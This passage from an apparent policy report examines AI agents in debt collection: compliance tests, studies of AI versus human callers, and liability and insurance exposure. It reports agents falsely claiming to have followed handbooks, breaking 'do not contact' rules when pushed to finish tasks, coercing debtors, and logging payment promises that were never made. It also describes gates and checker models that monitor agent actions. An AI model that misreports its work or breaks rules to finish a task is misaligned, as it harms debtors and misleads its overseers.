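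Someone other than the document's author should therefore write a second set of tests, starting from the law and the creditor's policy. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might work. It extracts 53 distinct obligations from US regulations and specifies when each applies and what evidence in a conversation would show that the agent had met it. A collection agency's compliance staff could do the same for disputes and identity checks. The staff should withhold some of the tests from the vendor so that it can't tune the agent to pass them.

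Independent tests can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in a standard test of airline agents, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies. When an agent fails such a test, somebody still has to decide whether the agent or the test is at fault.

Using a language model to turn a written policy into code saves work but creates new errors. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found that "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two the agent needed to authenticate anyone. In collections, a similar rule would stop the agent from opening the record that contains the date of birth it has to check. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer because the rules could not work as written. The researchers also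 ran the finished rules on old conversations to see which actions would have been blocked. During development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 96% of the relevant actions in conversations that had gone well.

An agent can also follow a rule as intended and still treat people badly. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (Luo, Luo et al., 2025) describes an agent at China Merchants Bank that chooses from a library of more than 1,000 approved replies. A language model drafted the replies from real calls, and experts reviewed them. The replies cover nine strategies, including "Pressure Through Family". A reply of that kind might suggest borrowing from relatives or threaten to involve them, and the agent would reliably deliver either. Whoever approved the reply should be accountable for the result.

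### How well models follow written policy

For the 27 unchecked constraints, and for any agent that speaks freely, compliance depends on how well the model follows instructions. Recent tests suggest that models still do this unreliably, especially when the policy is long or someone is pressing the agent to finish.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gave agents office tasks along with company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best agent passed 36.2% of trials, and most leading systems passed fewer than 25%. The agents skipped checks, let a recent request override the handbook, or falsely claimed to have complied. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* tests how well agents find the right information and resolve banking requests. Its top score was 51.3% at the start of December 2026. Both tests are deliberately difficult, so an agent that only reminds people of a due date should do much better.

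In CXBench, Yu and colleagues checked whether agents reached the right result and whether they followed the required process. An agent might, for example, file a customer's dispute correctly but not tell her that she also had to confirm it in writing. Seven models each handled 120 simulated requests in banking, insurance and other regulated services. They reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%, so a manager who looked only at completed requests would think the agents were excellent.

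The CXBench grading was strict, since one minor omission failed a run. A language model did much of the grading, but it doesn't seem to have been harsher than a person. It passed 33 of the 120 conversations that an expert also reviewed, and the expert passed 27. The seven models tested were not the newest available, and current ones may do better.

Customers can also pressure an agent into departing from its procedure. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) simulated calls about lost credit cards, in which the agent had to offer to freeze the card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly. A debtor who says "just tell me what I owe" puts similar pressure on an agent to skip an identity check.

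The firm may also put pressure on the agent. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as a rule against contacting people marked "do not contact". When the rule was in a company document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. When the researchers also told the models to keep going until the task was done, and sent them back to work if they stopped, the figure rose to 43.6%. When the user stated the rule in the request, the models broke it in only 8.5% of runs, even under the same pressure.

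In 98% of the cases where an agent under pressure broke a rule set out in a document, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used one of its work tools. Violation rates ranged from 1% to 90% across models. A vendor can therefore reduce breaches by choosing a model with a lower violation rate and putting important rules directly in its instructions. A deploying firm may reverse some of that reduction if it tells the agent to keep trying until it secures a payment.

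### What locks can and cannot do

Software that blocks a forbidden action works better than an instruction not to take it. In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues placed a gate between a model and its tools. Before the agent changed a booking or an order, the gate checked the relevant rules against what the customer had said and what the tools had returned, ignoring the model's own claims. The share of these changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer, without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. But the gate controls only actions, so it cannot stop the agent from making a threat.

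The closest test to a collections call comes from *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), by Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues at Veris AI. In it, 14 voice agents handled simulated calls about electricity bills and payment arrangements. The software blocked access to each account until the caller passed an identity check, and the agents kept to that restriction in 99.0% of calls. But they made all the required account changes, and no others, in only 54.8% of calls. The best agent completed 44.7% of calls without any error, and the worst 17.3%.

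A second model can check some of what a gate cannot. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second model reads the conversation and the policy before the agent acts. With this check, the share of airline tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points across three leading models. But the check takes time. When the NOMOS researchers built their own version, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average. That might be acceptable in a webchat, but a customer on the phone may think the call has dropped.

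### Letting the agent negotiate

Negotiation is harder to turn into rules because two plans can both be within policy when the debtor can afford only one. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models negotiated with simulated debtors and could offer discounts of up to 30% and repayment over 3 to 24 months. Software could easily enforce those limits, but they allowed both a 6-month plan that used up all of one debtor's savings and a 12-month plan that left him solvent.

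The models conceded more than human collectors. Two finance professionals arranged to recover 98.5% of the debt on average, while the models arranged to recover 87% to 96%. These larger concessions did not reliably help the debtors, because most models also scored worse than the professionals on a measure of the debtor's later financial health. The models seem to have conceded to reach agreement without working out what the debtor could afford.

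Wang and colleagues then added a planning step to one model. Its recovery score rose slightly, from 0.740 to 0.766, but the debtors' health score fell from 0.771 to 0.335. A firm that measured only recovery would have accepted the planning step and missed the harm. When they also added a neutral judge to review each proposal, recovery rose to 0.847 and the health score rose to 0.706.

In their debt collection study, Yang and colleagues tested 16 models on simulated debtors with different temperaments. Most models reached agreement less than 75% of the time, and some were "subtly coercive", stressing legal consequences without acknowledging distress. Overall, the models reached agreement with 65% of debtors, but with 80% of those classed as "helpless". The helpless debtors' plans scored lowest for long-term sustainability, at 90.7% compared with 94.9% overall. People who feel they have no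 choice may agree too readily, which is a reason to treat quick agreement with some caution.

Both studies had co-authors at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Both also used older models and simulated debtors, so they can't show how often a current agent would agree to an unaffordable plan with a real customer. They do suggest a rule worth building into the software, which would require the agent to ask about income and essential spending and would block any plan with payments larger than the difference. The rule would depend on honest and accurate answers, but it would at least stop the agent from sacrificing affordability to reach an agreement quickly.

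### Tracing a failure to the model, the rules or the data

The same bad call can have different causes. If the agent keeps asking Ben for $266, the landlord may not have reported the settlement, the procedure may have no step for handling disputes, or the model may have misunderstood him. The firm can find the cause by replaying the call and changing one thing at a time. It could correct the balance first, then restore the old balance and add the dispute step. Because a model may answer differently each time, the firm should run each version many times.

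In three of the electricity tasks that Meyer and colleagues set, the caller had missed an instalment, but the main account tool covered only ordinary bills and showed the arrears as zero. All 14 agents failed these tasks, typically by repeating the zero. Each could have found the missed instalment with another tool, so the errors came partly from the models. Still, correcting the misleading field would probably help every agent, whereas replacing the model might not help.

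| Failure | Likely source | How to check | Who should correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent demands a debt already settled | Account data | Compare the agent's record with the creditor's | Creditor or deploying firm |
| Agent treats "I've paid" as a refusal, although the procedure covers disputes | Model | Replay the reply in different words | Vendor |
| Agent has no way to record a dispute | Rules | Read the procedure | Whoever wrote it, and the deploying firm that approved it |
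| Agent refuses £40 a month because the minimum is £50 | Rules | Check whether it refuses every time | Deploying firm |
| Agent claims to have set up a plan that doesn't exist | Model or a failed tool | Compare the recording with the tool log | Vendor |
| Agent answers a voice on the television | Speech software | Listen to the recording | Vendor |

No rule about debt collection would have fixed the trouble the agents had with television noise in the electricity tests. They completed 38.7% of calls without background noise but only 8.6% with a television on, because they often treated the broadcast as the caller's voice.

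The table is harder to apply when the vendor writes the procedure and the deploying firm only approves it. The vendor should answer for errors that a competent designer would have avoided, such as recording silence as success. The firm should answer for choices that depend on its own policy, such as the £50 minimum, and for any error its compliance staff could have found by reading the procedure.

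### What a field trial would have to show

None of this research shows that an agent limited to approved sentences breaks fewer rules with real debtors. A trial could test this by randomly assigning accounts to such an agent, to an agent that writes its own sentences but otherwise has the same built-in restrictions, or to human collectors.

Large trials are feasible. Luo and colleagues tested their new replies on about 600,000 calls at China Merchants Bank over a month and reported a 0.5% improvement in recovery. They did not report complaints, broken payment plans or breaches of conduct rules, so the trial shows only that the new replies brought in slightly more money.

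In a better trial, independent reviewers would listen to a random sample of calls from each group without knowing which kind of agent the vendor had supplied. They would count disclosures to the wrong person, missed disputes and missed signs of illness. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% breach rate from a 0.5% one, they would need about 4,700 calls per group, or roughly a day of Zoey's conversations, even if they noticed every breach. The firm should also follow the customers for at least six months to see who kept up their payments, and count how many hung up or asked for a person because no approved sentence answered their question.

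Customers' ratings would not be enough to catch the agent's errors. In the electricity tests, the simulated callers considered their requests settled in 2,072 calls, and 54% of those calls contained an error. A caller who hears "your payment plan is set up" has no way to check whether the agent recorded it.

The creditor should also change its procedure partway through the trial, for example by lowering the minimum payment or adding a disclosure. Creditors regularly make such changes, and a vendor that needed weeks to retrain and retest its agent might leave it following the old rules in the meantime.

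## What changes for customers when AI callers replace people

An AI agent that followed every rule might still serve some customers worse than a person would. That would be a reason to make firms offer a person to anyone who asks, not only to customers who want a decision reviewed. From 1 January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of asking, or at a scheduled time within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Firms will have to pay for those staff, so it matters what customers gain from speaking to a person and which customers gain most. The most detailed evidence comes from a lender that was mainly interested in which callers brought in more money.

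### A Chinese lender's AI callers

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese online lender with about 10 million active users, most of them under 30. The lender has used AI callers since 2018, alongside more than 2,000 human callers. Calls start on the second day after a missed payment. The researchers measured how much of the overdue amount the lender had recovered by a given day, counting later payments as worth slightly less.

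Their first comparison used regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases on either side of a cut-off. The lender left nearly all debts with up to 300 yuan (about $42) of principal to AI callers permanently, but moved larger debts to human callers by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so if repayment jumps at the cut-off, the likely cause is the change of caller. The researchers used about a million debts of between 100 and 500 yuan, and checked that borrowers' age, sex, education and credit scores did not jump at the same point. AI also made many of the early calls just above the cut-off, so this comparison understates the difference in the first few days.

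The second comparison was a randomised experiment with 147,424 borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan. AI called half of them from day two to day five, and people took over on day six. People called the other half throughout.

| Days past due | Shortfall when AI kept the case (small debts) | Shortfall when AI called only until day five (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
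| 2 | 3.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 5.0 points | 12.1 points |
| 10 | 7.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 90 | 6.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 360 | 4.6 points | 0.7 points |

Repayment shortfalls are given in percentage points of the overdue amount. In the randomised experiment, human callers who took over from AI closed most of the gap within days. After a year, though, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment than those whom only people had called. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers with another payment due the following month, 62.7% of those first called by AI missed it, compared with 60.4% of those called only by people. A year later there was still a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

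A weak first call doesn't usually have such a lasting effect. Borrowers first called by a person at a weekend, or by an inexperienced collector, also paid less at first, but they caught up within a few days. Choi and colleagues therefore suspect that AI contact itself does some damage. They acknowledge that even these weaker human calls worked much better than the AI's, so an equally ineffective person might do the same damage.

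### Promises to a machine

Choi and colleagues think people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less uncomfortable about breaking it. On the first call they answered, 65% of borrowers called by a person promised to pay, compared with 44% of those called by the AI. Among borrowers who promised, 54% of those called by a person and 34% of those called by the AI paid the same day.

A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a customer's promise to pay and found no such promise in 16 of them. This is worrying for those customers, but it explains little of the gap. If the 16% who had not promised paid at the same rate as other people who made no promise, about 37% of the genuine promisers paid the same day, still far below 54%.

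Other explanations are harder to rule out, so the experiment provides strong evidence that the AI recovered less money but weaker evidence about why. The AI's conversations lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for people, so the AI may have been worse at answering questions. Human callers also phoned more often. And because borrowers chose whether to promise to pay, those who promised a person may have differed from those who promised the AI.

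Part of the human advantage also came from calling people the borrower knew, which many customers would hate. Borrowers had to name two "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, and by the fourth day human callers were phoning these contacts much more often than the AI was. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day five, and the AI's shortfall on day four fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. The AI may have improved for other reasons too, but some of the extra money people collected probably came from embarrassing borrowers in front of their families. Regulation F would bar US collectors from making most of these calls.

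### How far this applies to today's agents

These calls concerned debts that went into collection between April 2021 and late 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. The AI spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and sorted each reply into one of seven categories. If a borrower said he had already paid, the AI answered that the records still showed a balance, that the company would check again, and that he could look at the app himself. Current voice agents run on language models, as Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note, so they should do better where the old AI failed because it could not hold a conversation.

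AI callers that sound more human may do no better if the problem is that customers know they are talking to a machine. The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study, mainly to improve its understanding of speech. The version in use by late 2021 recovered 3 percentage points more than the earliest one in the first five days, but Choi and colleagues found no sign that it did less lasting damage. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was a machine, its success rate fell by about 80%. EU law now generally requires that disclosure, so a more human voice may not solve the problem there.

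*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a newer trial of AI under human supervision. In August 2024, the online retailer Alibaba gave an AI agent to a randomly chosen group of its customer service workers, who supervised it on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. This arrangement is closer to the way many firms now use AI, but the trial lasted only 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the next day. That left no group without AI for the kind of year-long comparison that Choi and colleagues used to find lasting effects. The customers also weren't being asked to pay a debt.

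### Choosing whom to call

AI may be better at deciding whom to call than at making the call. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) describes an experiment that a Dutch collection agency ran from June 2020 to January 2021. The agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same team of people called both groups. Borrowers in the algorithm's group repaid more and received fewer calls.

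Choosing whom to call and making the call need different abilities. Some borrowers will pay without a reminder and others won't pay however often they are called, so the choice depends on predicting who is in between, where a call is most useful. An algorithm can look for patterns across thousands of past accounts, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone. A caller has to listen, explain, and sometimes work out that the debt is wrong. A firm therefore can't cite the Dutch result as evidence that its voice agent works, and the Chinese result is no reason to go back to choosing calls by hand.

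The Dutch algorithm also depended on human callers, because the notes they typed about borrowers contained useful signals. If an AI agent takes over the calls and records only "refused to pay", the software that chooses the next calls may have less useful information.

Fewer calls are good for most debtors, but an algorithm that predicts repayment may also skip people who need help. A borrower who has lost her job is unlikely to pay this month, so the software might not call her before the debt goes to court. A call offering a payment pause would have helped her a lot, though the agency would have gained little from it.

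### Feeling judged by a collector

Some customers may prefer a machine because they are ashamed of the debt. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) recruited 3,514 people online across 11 European countries and randomly assigned each to read one of two phone conversations. The debtor arranged the same payment plan in both, either with a person or with an AI assistant. The researchers then estimated how likely participants were to agree with statements about the call.

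| Reaction to the call | Human collector | AI collector |
|---|---|---|
| Felt judged | 19% | 11% |
| Found the process fair | 90% | 87% |
| Felt treated with empathy | 79% | 75% |
| Trusted the information | 85% | 84% |
| Found the call efficient | 89% | 91% |

The largest difference was in feeling judged, and it grew with age. The other differences were small, and the one for trust was not statistically significant.

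PAIR Finance, a German company that uses AI to collect debts, commissioned the study, and two of the three researchers work there, one of them as chief executive. The company's press release, *Europe-wide study* (2026), reports that 61% of participants felt judged after the human conversation and 39% after the AI one. These figures also appear in the paper, but are hard to reconcile with its estimates of 19% and 11%. The 61% and 39% add up to 100%, as do nearly all the similar pairs in the paper, so they probably show how the people who felt judged were split between the two groups. If so, most participants did not feel judged by either collector.

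The scripts also favoured the AI in ways that had little to do with judgement. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports that the debtor waited ten minutes for the person but only ten seconds for the AI. In both scripts the debtor rang the agency, accepted that he owed the money, and got the plan he wanted. Neither script included a collector who rang during dinner, got the balance wrong or refused an offer. Participants also had to imagine how they would feel about a debt that wasn't theirs.

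Still, the result fits the Chinese one fairly well. A borrower who doesn't feel judged by a machine may also feel less obliged to pay. That could help someone who would otherwise promise money she needs for rent, but hurt someone who can afford to pay and forgets, because the Chinese lender reports borrowers to credit agencies after 90 days. A right to ask for a person seems better than requiring one on every call, which would take the AI away from people who find it easier to talk to.

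### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Lunar

Companies that replaced customer service staff with AI have had mixed results, and the best-known reversals were smaller than they sound. Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month in 2024, about two-thirds of the total, and the company compared its output to the work of 700 agents. Klarna began recruiting people again in May 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that the new scheme had only two agents. Customer Experience Dive reported that the AI still handled two-thirds of enquiries, and Klarna said that repeat problems had fallen by 25% since the assistant's launch.

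Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. By early 2026 it estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. On 17 November it gave a small group of users a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). The main change in 2025 was its greater emphasis on access to a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was critical to be clear that there would "be always a human if you want", according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*.

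Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its voice bot and later restored 45 of the 90 jobs it had planned to cut, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the bank apologised to the staff. The bank reversed the cuts after the union took a case to the workplace tribunal, so customers can't count on every bank to notice such a mistake on its own.

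The bank continued to use AI and cut jobs. In July 2026 it announced 176 cuts in technology and engineering. At about the same time, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an AI agent that connects customers to the right support. In November, The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that the bank was expected to have shed about 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. It is unclear how many of those losses are due to AI, since Australian banks have also moved work abroad.

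The Nordic bank Lunar reports a better experience. Its technology chief told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, that the AI now completes 80% of customer sessions without a person, and that 70% of those sessions get the top satisfaction rating. He said that share was higher than when people answered everything. But the sessions the AI completes alone are probably the easier ones, while the old ratings covered every kind of problem, so a fair comparison would include the 20% of sessions that go to staff.

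### Who gets a person without a rule

Some firms may keep human staff available to compete for customers. *Poll finds many US AI users bend the truth for humans* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 77% of 1,000 US adults who regularly use AI said they would be more likely to choose a company that guaranteed human support. TELUS Digital, which sells customer service, ran the poll. Debtors can't switch collectors, so such a guarantee doesn't help them.

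A lender acting in its own interest would offer human callers to the wrong customers. After subtracting callers' pay, Choi and colleagues found that AI did about as well as people on the smallest debts over the long run, but still did worse on the largest. A lender that wants to maximise profit will therefore save its staff for large balances. According to Sacra, Siemiatkowski has also described human service at Klarna as something for VIPs. Someone asked for $40 she has already paid needs to reach a person as much as someone asked for $4,000, but is much less likely to get one.

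AI also makes it cheap to keep calling about small sums. A year after borrowers fell behind on small debts, the Chinese lender's AI was still calling them almost twice a day. Human callers had largely given up on similar debts long before then. A person who never paid could have received hundreds of calls about a debt of less than $42. Calling that often would exceed the US threshold for debt collectors, but customers elsewhere may have no such protection.

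The case for requiring access to a person is strongest for customers who dispute the debt, can't afford what the AI agent is allowed to offer, or have trouble making themselves understood. Many of these customers will have small balances. The AI may well be the better service for customers who only want to check a due date or make a payment.

### What repayment leaves out

Repayment was a sensible measure for Choi and colleagues, who wanted to know how well AI persuades people to do something costly. But it measures what the creditor gained and is a poor guide to whether the customer was treated fairly. Suppose human callers get money from 60 customers in 100 and an AI agent gets it from 50. The lender sees ten missed payments, but if two of those ten customers had already paid the debt and four would have had to skip their rent to pay, six of them were better off because the AI was less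 persuasive.

Among the small debts, the AI's long-run shortfall was largest for borrowers with the worst credit scores. Human callers may have helped those borrowers find a way to pay that kept their records clean, or pushed them into paying before they had bought food, and the repayment figures would look the same in either case.

A better trial would record what happened to the customers as well:

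| Outcome | How to record it | How it affects the repayment figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments | Check a random sample of paid debts against the original creditor's records | Counts as a success |
| Unaffordable plans | Ask customers months later about missed rent, unpaid bills and new borrowing | Counts as a success until the plan breaks |
| Complaints | Have independent reviewers count them from recordings | None |
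| Time taken to correct an error | Measure from the first objection to the corrected account | Counts as a failure to collect |
| Number of calls | Use the phone records | More calls may raise it |
| Requests for a person | Compare the number made with the number met | None |

To test the value of access to a person, the lender could randomly divide its customers into three groups. People would call the first group. An AI agent would call the second, tell customers at the start that they could switch to a person at any time, and transfer them immediately if they asked. The AI agent would also call the third group, but with the usual handover triggers. If wrongful payments and unaffordable plans were as rare in the second group as in the first, there would be little reason to require human callers.

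The trial would have to be large, because the worst outcomes are uncommon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful payments from one in 1,000 customers to two in 1,000, it would need about 24,000 customers in each group and a way to check every payment. The Chinese lender's experiment had about 74,000 in each group, so with the right records it could have found out whether its callers were collecting money that people didn't owe. In a trial that measured only repayment, a customer like Ben would count as a success if he gave in and paid the $266 a second time.

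## Who pays when one error reaches thousands of customers

If Ben had paid his $266 twice, ProCollect could have refunded him easily. If Eve had collected the same sum from 10,000 people who had also settled their debts, the refunds would come to $2.66 million, more than some small agencies are worth. If the deploying firm is responsible, those people know whom to ask for their money. The firm's contract with its vendor, its insurance, and the damages the law allows determine who ultimately bears the loss. These arrangements also affect how many errors occur, because a company that expects somebody else to pay has less reason to look for errors.

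### What a vendor's contract covers

A vendor usually indemnifies its client against a few kinds of claim, such as copyright infringement by the software. But vendors of calling software also commonly require the client to make sure it may lawfully call each number, and to cover the vendor's losses if the client gets this wrong. An agency that signs such a term could have to pay the vendor's lawyers as well as its own.

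The contract normally also caps the vendor's liability, often at the fees the client paid in the previous twelve months. The model developers Anthropic and OpenAI both used roughly that limit in their standard business terms in 2025. This cap depends on what the software costs, not on how many people it can harm, so it is a poor fit for an agent like Zoey, which can attempt 90,000 calls in a day.

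Exclusions may reduce the vendor's share further. Many contracts exclude liability for "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and some exclude fines. If an agent quotes 10,000 wrong balances, the vendor may agree to repair the software but argue that the refunds, extra staff and lost clients are indirect losses. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap or exclusion in a vendor's standard terms, though they are less willing to help a large company that could have negotiated a better deal.

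None of these terms limits what a customer can claim. Ben signed nothing with the vendor, so if the vendor itself broke the law, he could sue it for his full loss. The vendor might then use its indemnity to recover the money from the agency.

Other contract terms affect whether the agency can prove whose fault an error was. An audit right lets it inspect the vendor's tests and records. A duty to keep logs preserves the evidence if it lasts long enough. In the US, people generally have four years to sue over an unlawful AI-voice call, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days could leave the agency unable to show that a software update caused the calls.

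Notice of model changes gives the agency time to retest, but it can also shift the blame to the agency. If the agency had two weeks' notice and did nothing, the vendor will say the agency accepted the new version. A ten-person agency can't make 3,000 test calls in two weeks, so it should ask for the vendor's own test results along with the notice.

How the vendor is paid also matters. A vendor that charges by the minute earns the same whether or not the customer pays. Under Altur's other arrangement, the vendor earns a share of what it collects. If that share were 20%, it would earn about $53 when Ben paid $266 he didn't owe, and might keep that commission after the agency refunded him. It would earn no commission from a call in which the agent correctly recorded his dispute.

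### Whether an AI voice is "artificial"

In the United States, a calling error is most likely to lead to a very large bill under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress passed the act in 1991, long before AI agents could talk with customers about their debts.

The FCC's February 2024 ruling applies these TCPA restrictions to AI voices even when a live employee on the call controls the voice (Inside Global Tech, 2024). A firm therefore can't avoid them by having an employee direct the AI voice, although that employee could make the call in their own voice.

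*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if the caller follows the rules for artificial and prerecorded voices. The FCC (2024) overstated its ruling in a press release headline announcing that AI-generated voices in robocalls were now illegal.

The ruling has carried less weight since 20 June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. Before then, seven federal appeals courts had required trial courts to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). The Court held 6–3 that trial courts must interpret the law themselves, while "affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation" (quoted in National Law Review, *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders*, 2025).

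A court that considered the question afresh would probably still find that a computer-generated voice is artificial, because that is the word's ordinary meaning. The statute also lists artificial voices separately from prerecorded ones, which makes it harder for a vendor to argue that Congress was concerned about recordings that talk over people rather than agents that answer them.

*McLaughlin* could also hurt debt collectors. They have long relied on a 2008 FCC ruling that borrowers consent to collection calls when they give a lender their mobile number. Trial courts no longer have to follow that ruling either.

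### An invented example: 10,000 unlawful calls

Suppose a collection agency with a net worth of $2 million pays a vendor $25,000 a month for an AI agent. The agent normally checks whether a phone number now belongs to someone else. An update to the vendor's software disables that check, and the agent speaks to 10,000 strangers who never consented to its calls. Dialling 10,000 numbers would take less than an hour at the pace of Zoey's demonstration.

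Under the TCPA, each recipient can claim $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, without proving financial loss. The contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $300,000.

| | At $500 a call | At $1,500 a call |
|---|---|---|
| Total damages | $5 million | $15 million |
| Most the vendor owes the agency | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Left for the agency | $4.7 million | $14.7 million |
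| Unpaid after the agency has spent its $2 million | $2.7 million | $12.7 million |

The figures leave out insurance and legal costs. Even at the lower rate, the agency goes bankrupt, and the people it called bear more than half of the loss as unpaid damages. The vendor, whose update caused the error, pays 6% of the loss.

The higher rate would be hard to justify for calls made before anyone knew of the fault, but much easier for calls made after a dozen strangers had complained. A reviewer's power to pause the agent immediately could therefore be worth millions of dollars.

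The strangers could avoid the vendor's cap by suing the vendor directly, if a court agreed that the vendor had made the calls. Courts may reduce very large awards. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a company selling weight-loss products had made about 1.85 million unlawful calls, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022 an appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether such a large total was unconstitutional.

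The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) sets much lower damages for mass errors. Suppose the same agency's agent demands the wrong balance from 10,000 customers. A customer who sues alone can get up to $1,000 on top of any actual loss. In a class action, the named plaintiffs can get up to $1,000 each, but the rest of the class shares no more than $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is lower. For this agency, 1% is $20,000, or about $2 a customer. The agency would also have to pay for any losses customers could prove and for their lawyers.

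The same agency therefore risks 250 times as much in fixed damages for calling 10,000 strangers as for giving 10,000 debtors a false balance. Its managers have a much stronger financial reason to check phone numbers than to check debts, although a false balance could cost a customer far more than an unwanted call would. Many US credit agreements also require borrowers to bring claims individually before an arbitrator, so the debtors may be unable to join the kind of class action open to strangers who never signed an agreement.

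UK and EU law generally sets no fixed compensation per call. Customers can claim for their losses and, in some cases, for distress. Few would sue over a small sum, but the UK's FCA can require firms to set up redress schemes that compensate customers without a lawsuit.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The invented agency might expect its insurance to cover the rest. Until recently, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they could cover AI errors that insurers had never factored into their prices. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers became uneasy because AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims at once, and because they have few past losses to base a price on.

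Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy.

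PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites reporting by The Information that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Approval doesn't show how often insurers use the exclusions, though. In a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished in July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, said he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting it.

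The new ISO exclusions would change little in the invented example. ISO's standard general liability policy has excluded TCPA claims for well over a decade, and it doesn't usually cover purely financial losses, such as a debt paid twice. The new exclusions would be more likely to affect an agency if its AI agent revealed a debt to a customer's flatmate, because "personal injury" in these policies includes some invasions of privacy.

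Berkley's exclusion is a bigger threat to collection agencies because it applies to errors and omissions insurance, which pays for mistakes in a firm's professional work. As Carrier Management describes the wording, it excludes the use of AI as well as its development. An agency with this exclusion could be uninsured when an AI agent demands the wrong balance, even if its policy covers the same mistake by a human collector.

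Some cases will be harder to classify. The ISO wording excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. If a landlord forgets to report a settlement and an AI agent repeats the old balance, the insurer could argue that the harm arose out of AI, and the agency that it arose out of a bad record. Lyons expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

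Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* adds that cover can depend on how the customer's lawyers describe an incident. They might describe the same bad call as a professional error, a data breach or discrimination, each of which falls under a different policy. If each insurer narrows its policy separately, a firm with several policies can find that none covers the claim.

A few companies have begun selling insurance specifically for AI. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. The policy can apply when an agent exceeds its authority, produces inaccurate output or changes its behaviour over time. It may cover the costs of investigating the incident, correcting the output and notifying the people who received it, which are some of the main costs of a mass error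 in collections.

The invented agency would still have to read the Cowbell policy closely. Insurance Journal's list of third-party claims under the policy includes discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property damage, but not unwanted calls or payments that a customer did not owe. The policy may cover fines and consumer redress ordered by a regulator, where the law permits. In the UK, the FCA bars the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines, so they must pay those fines themselves.

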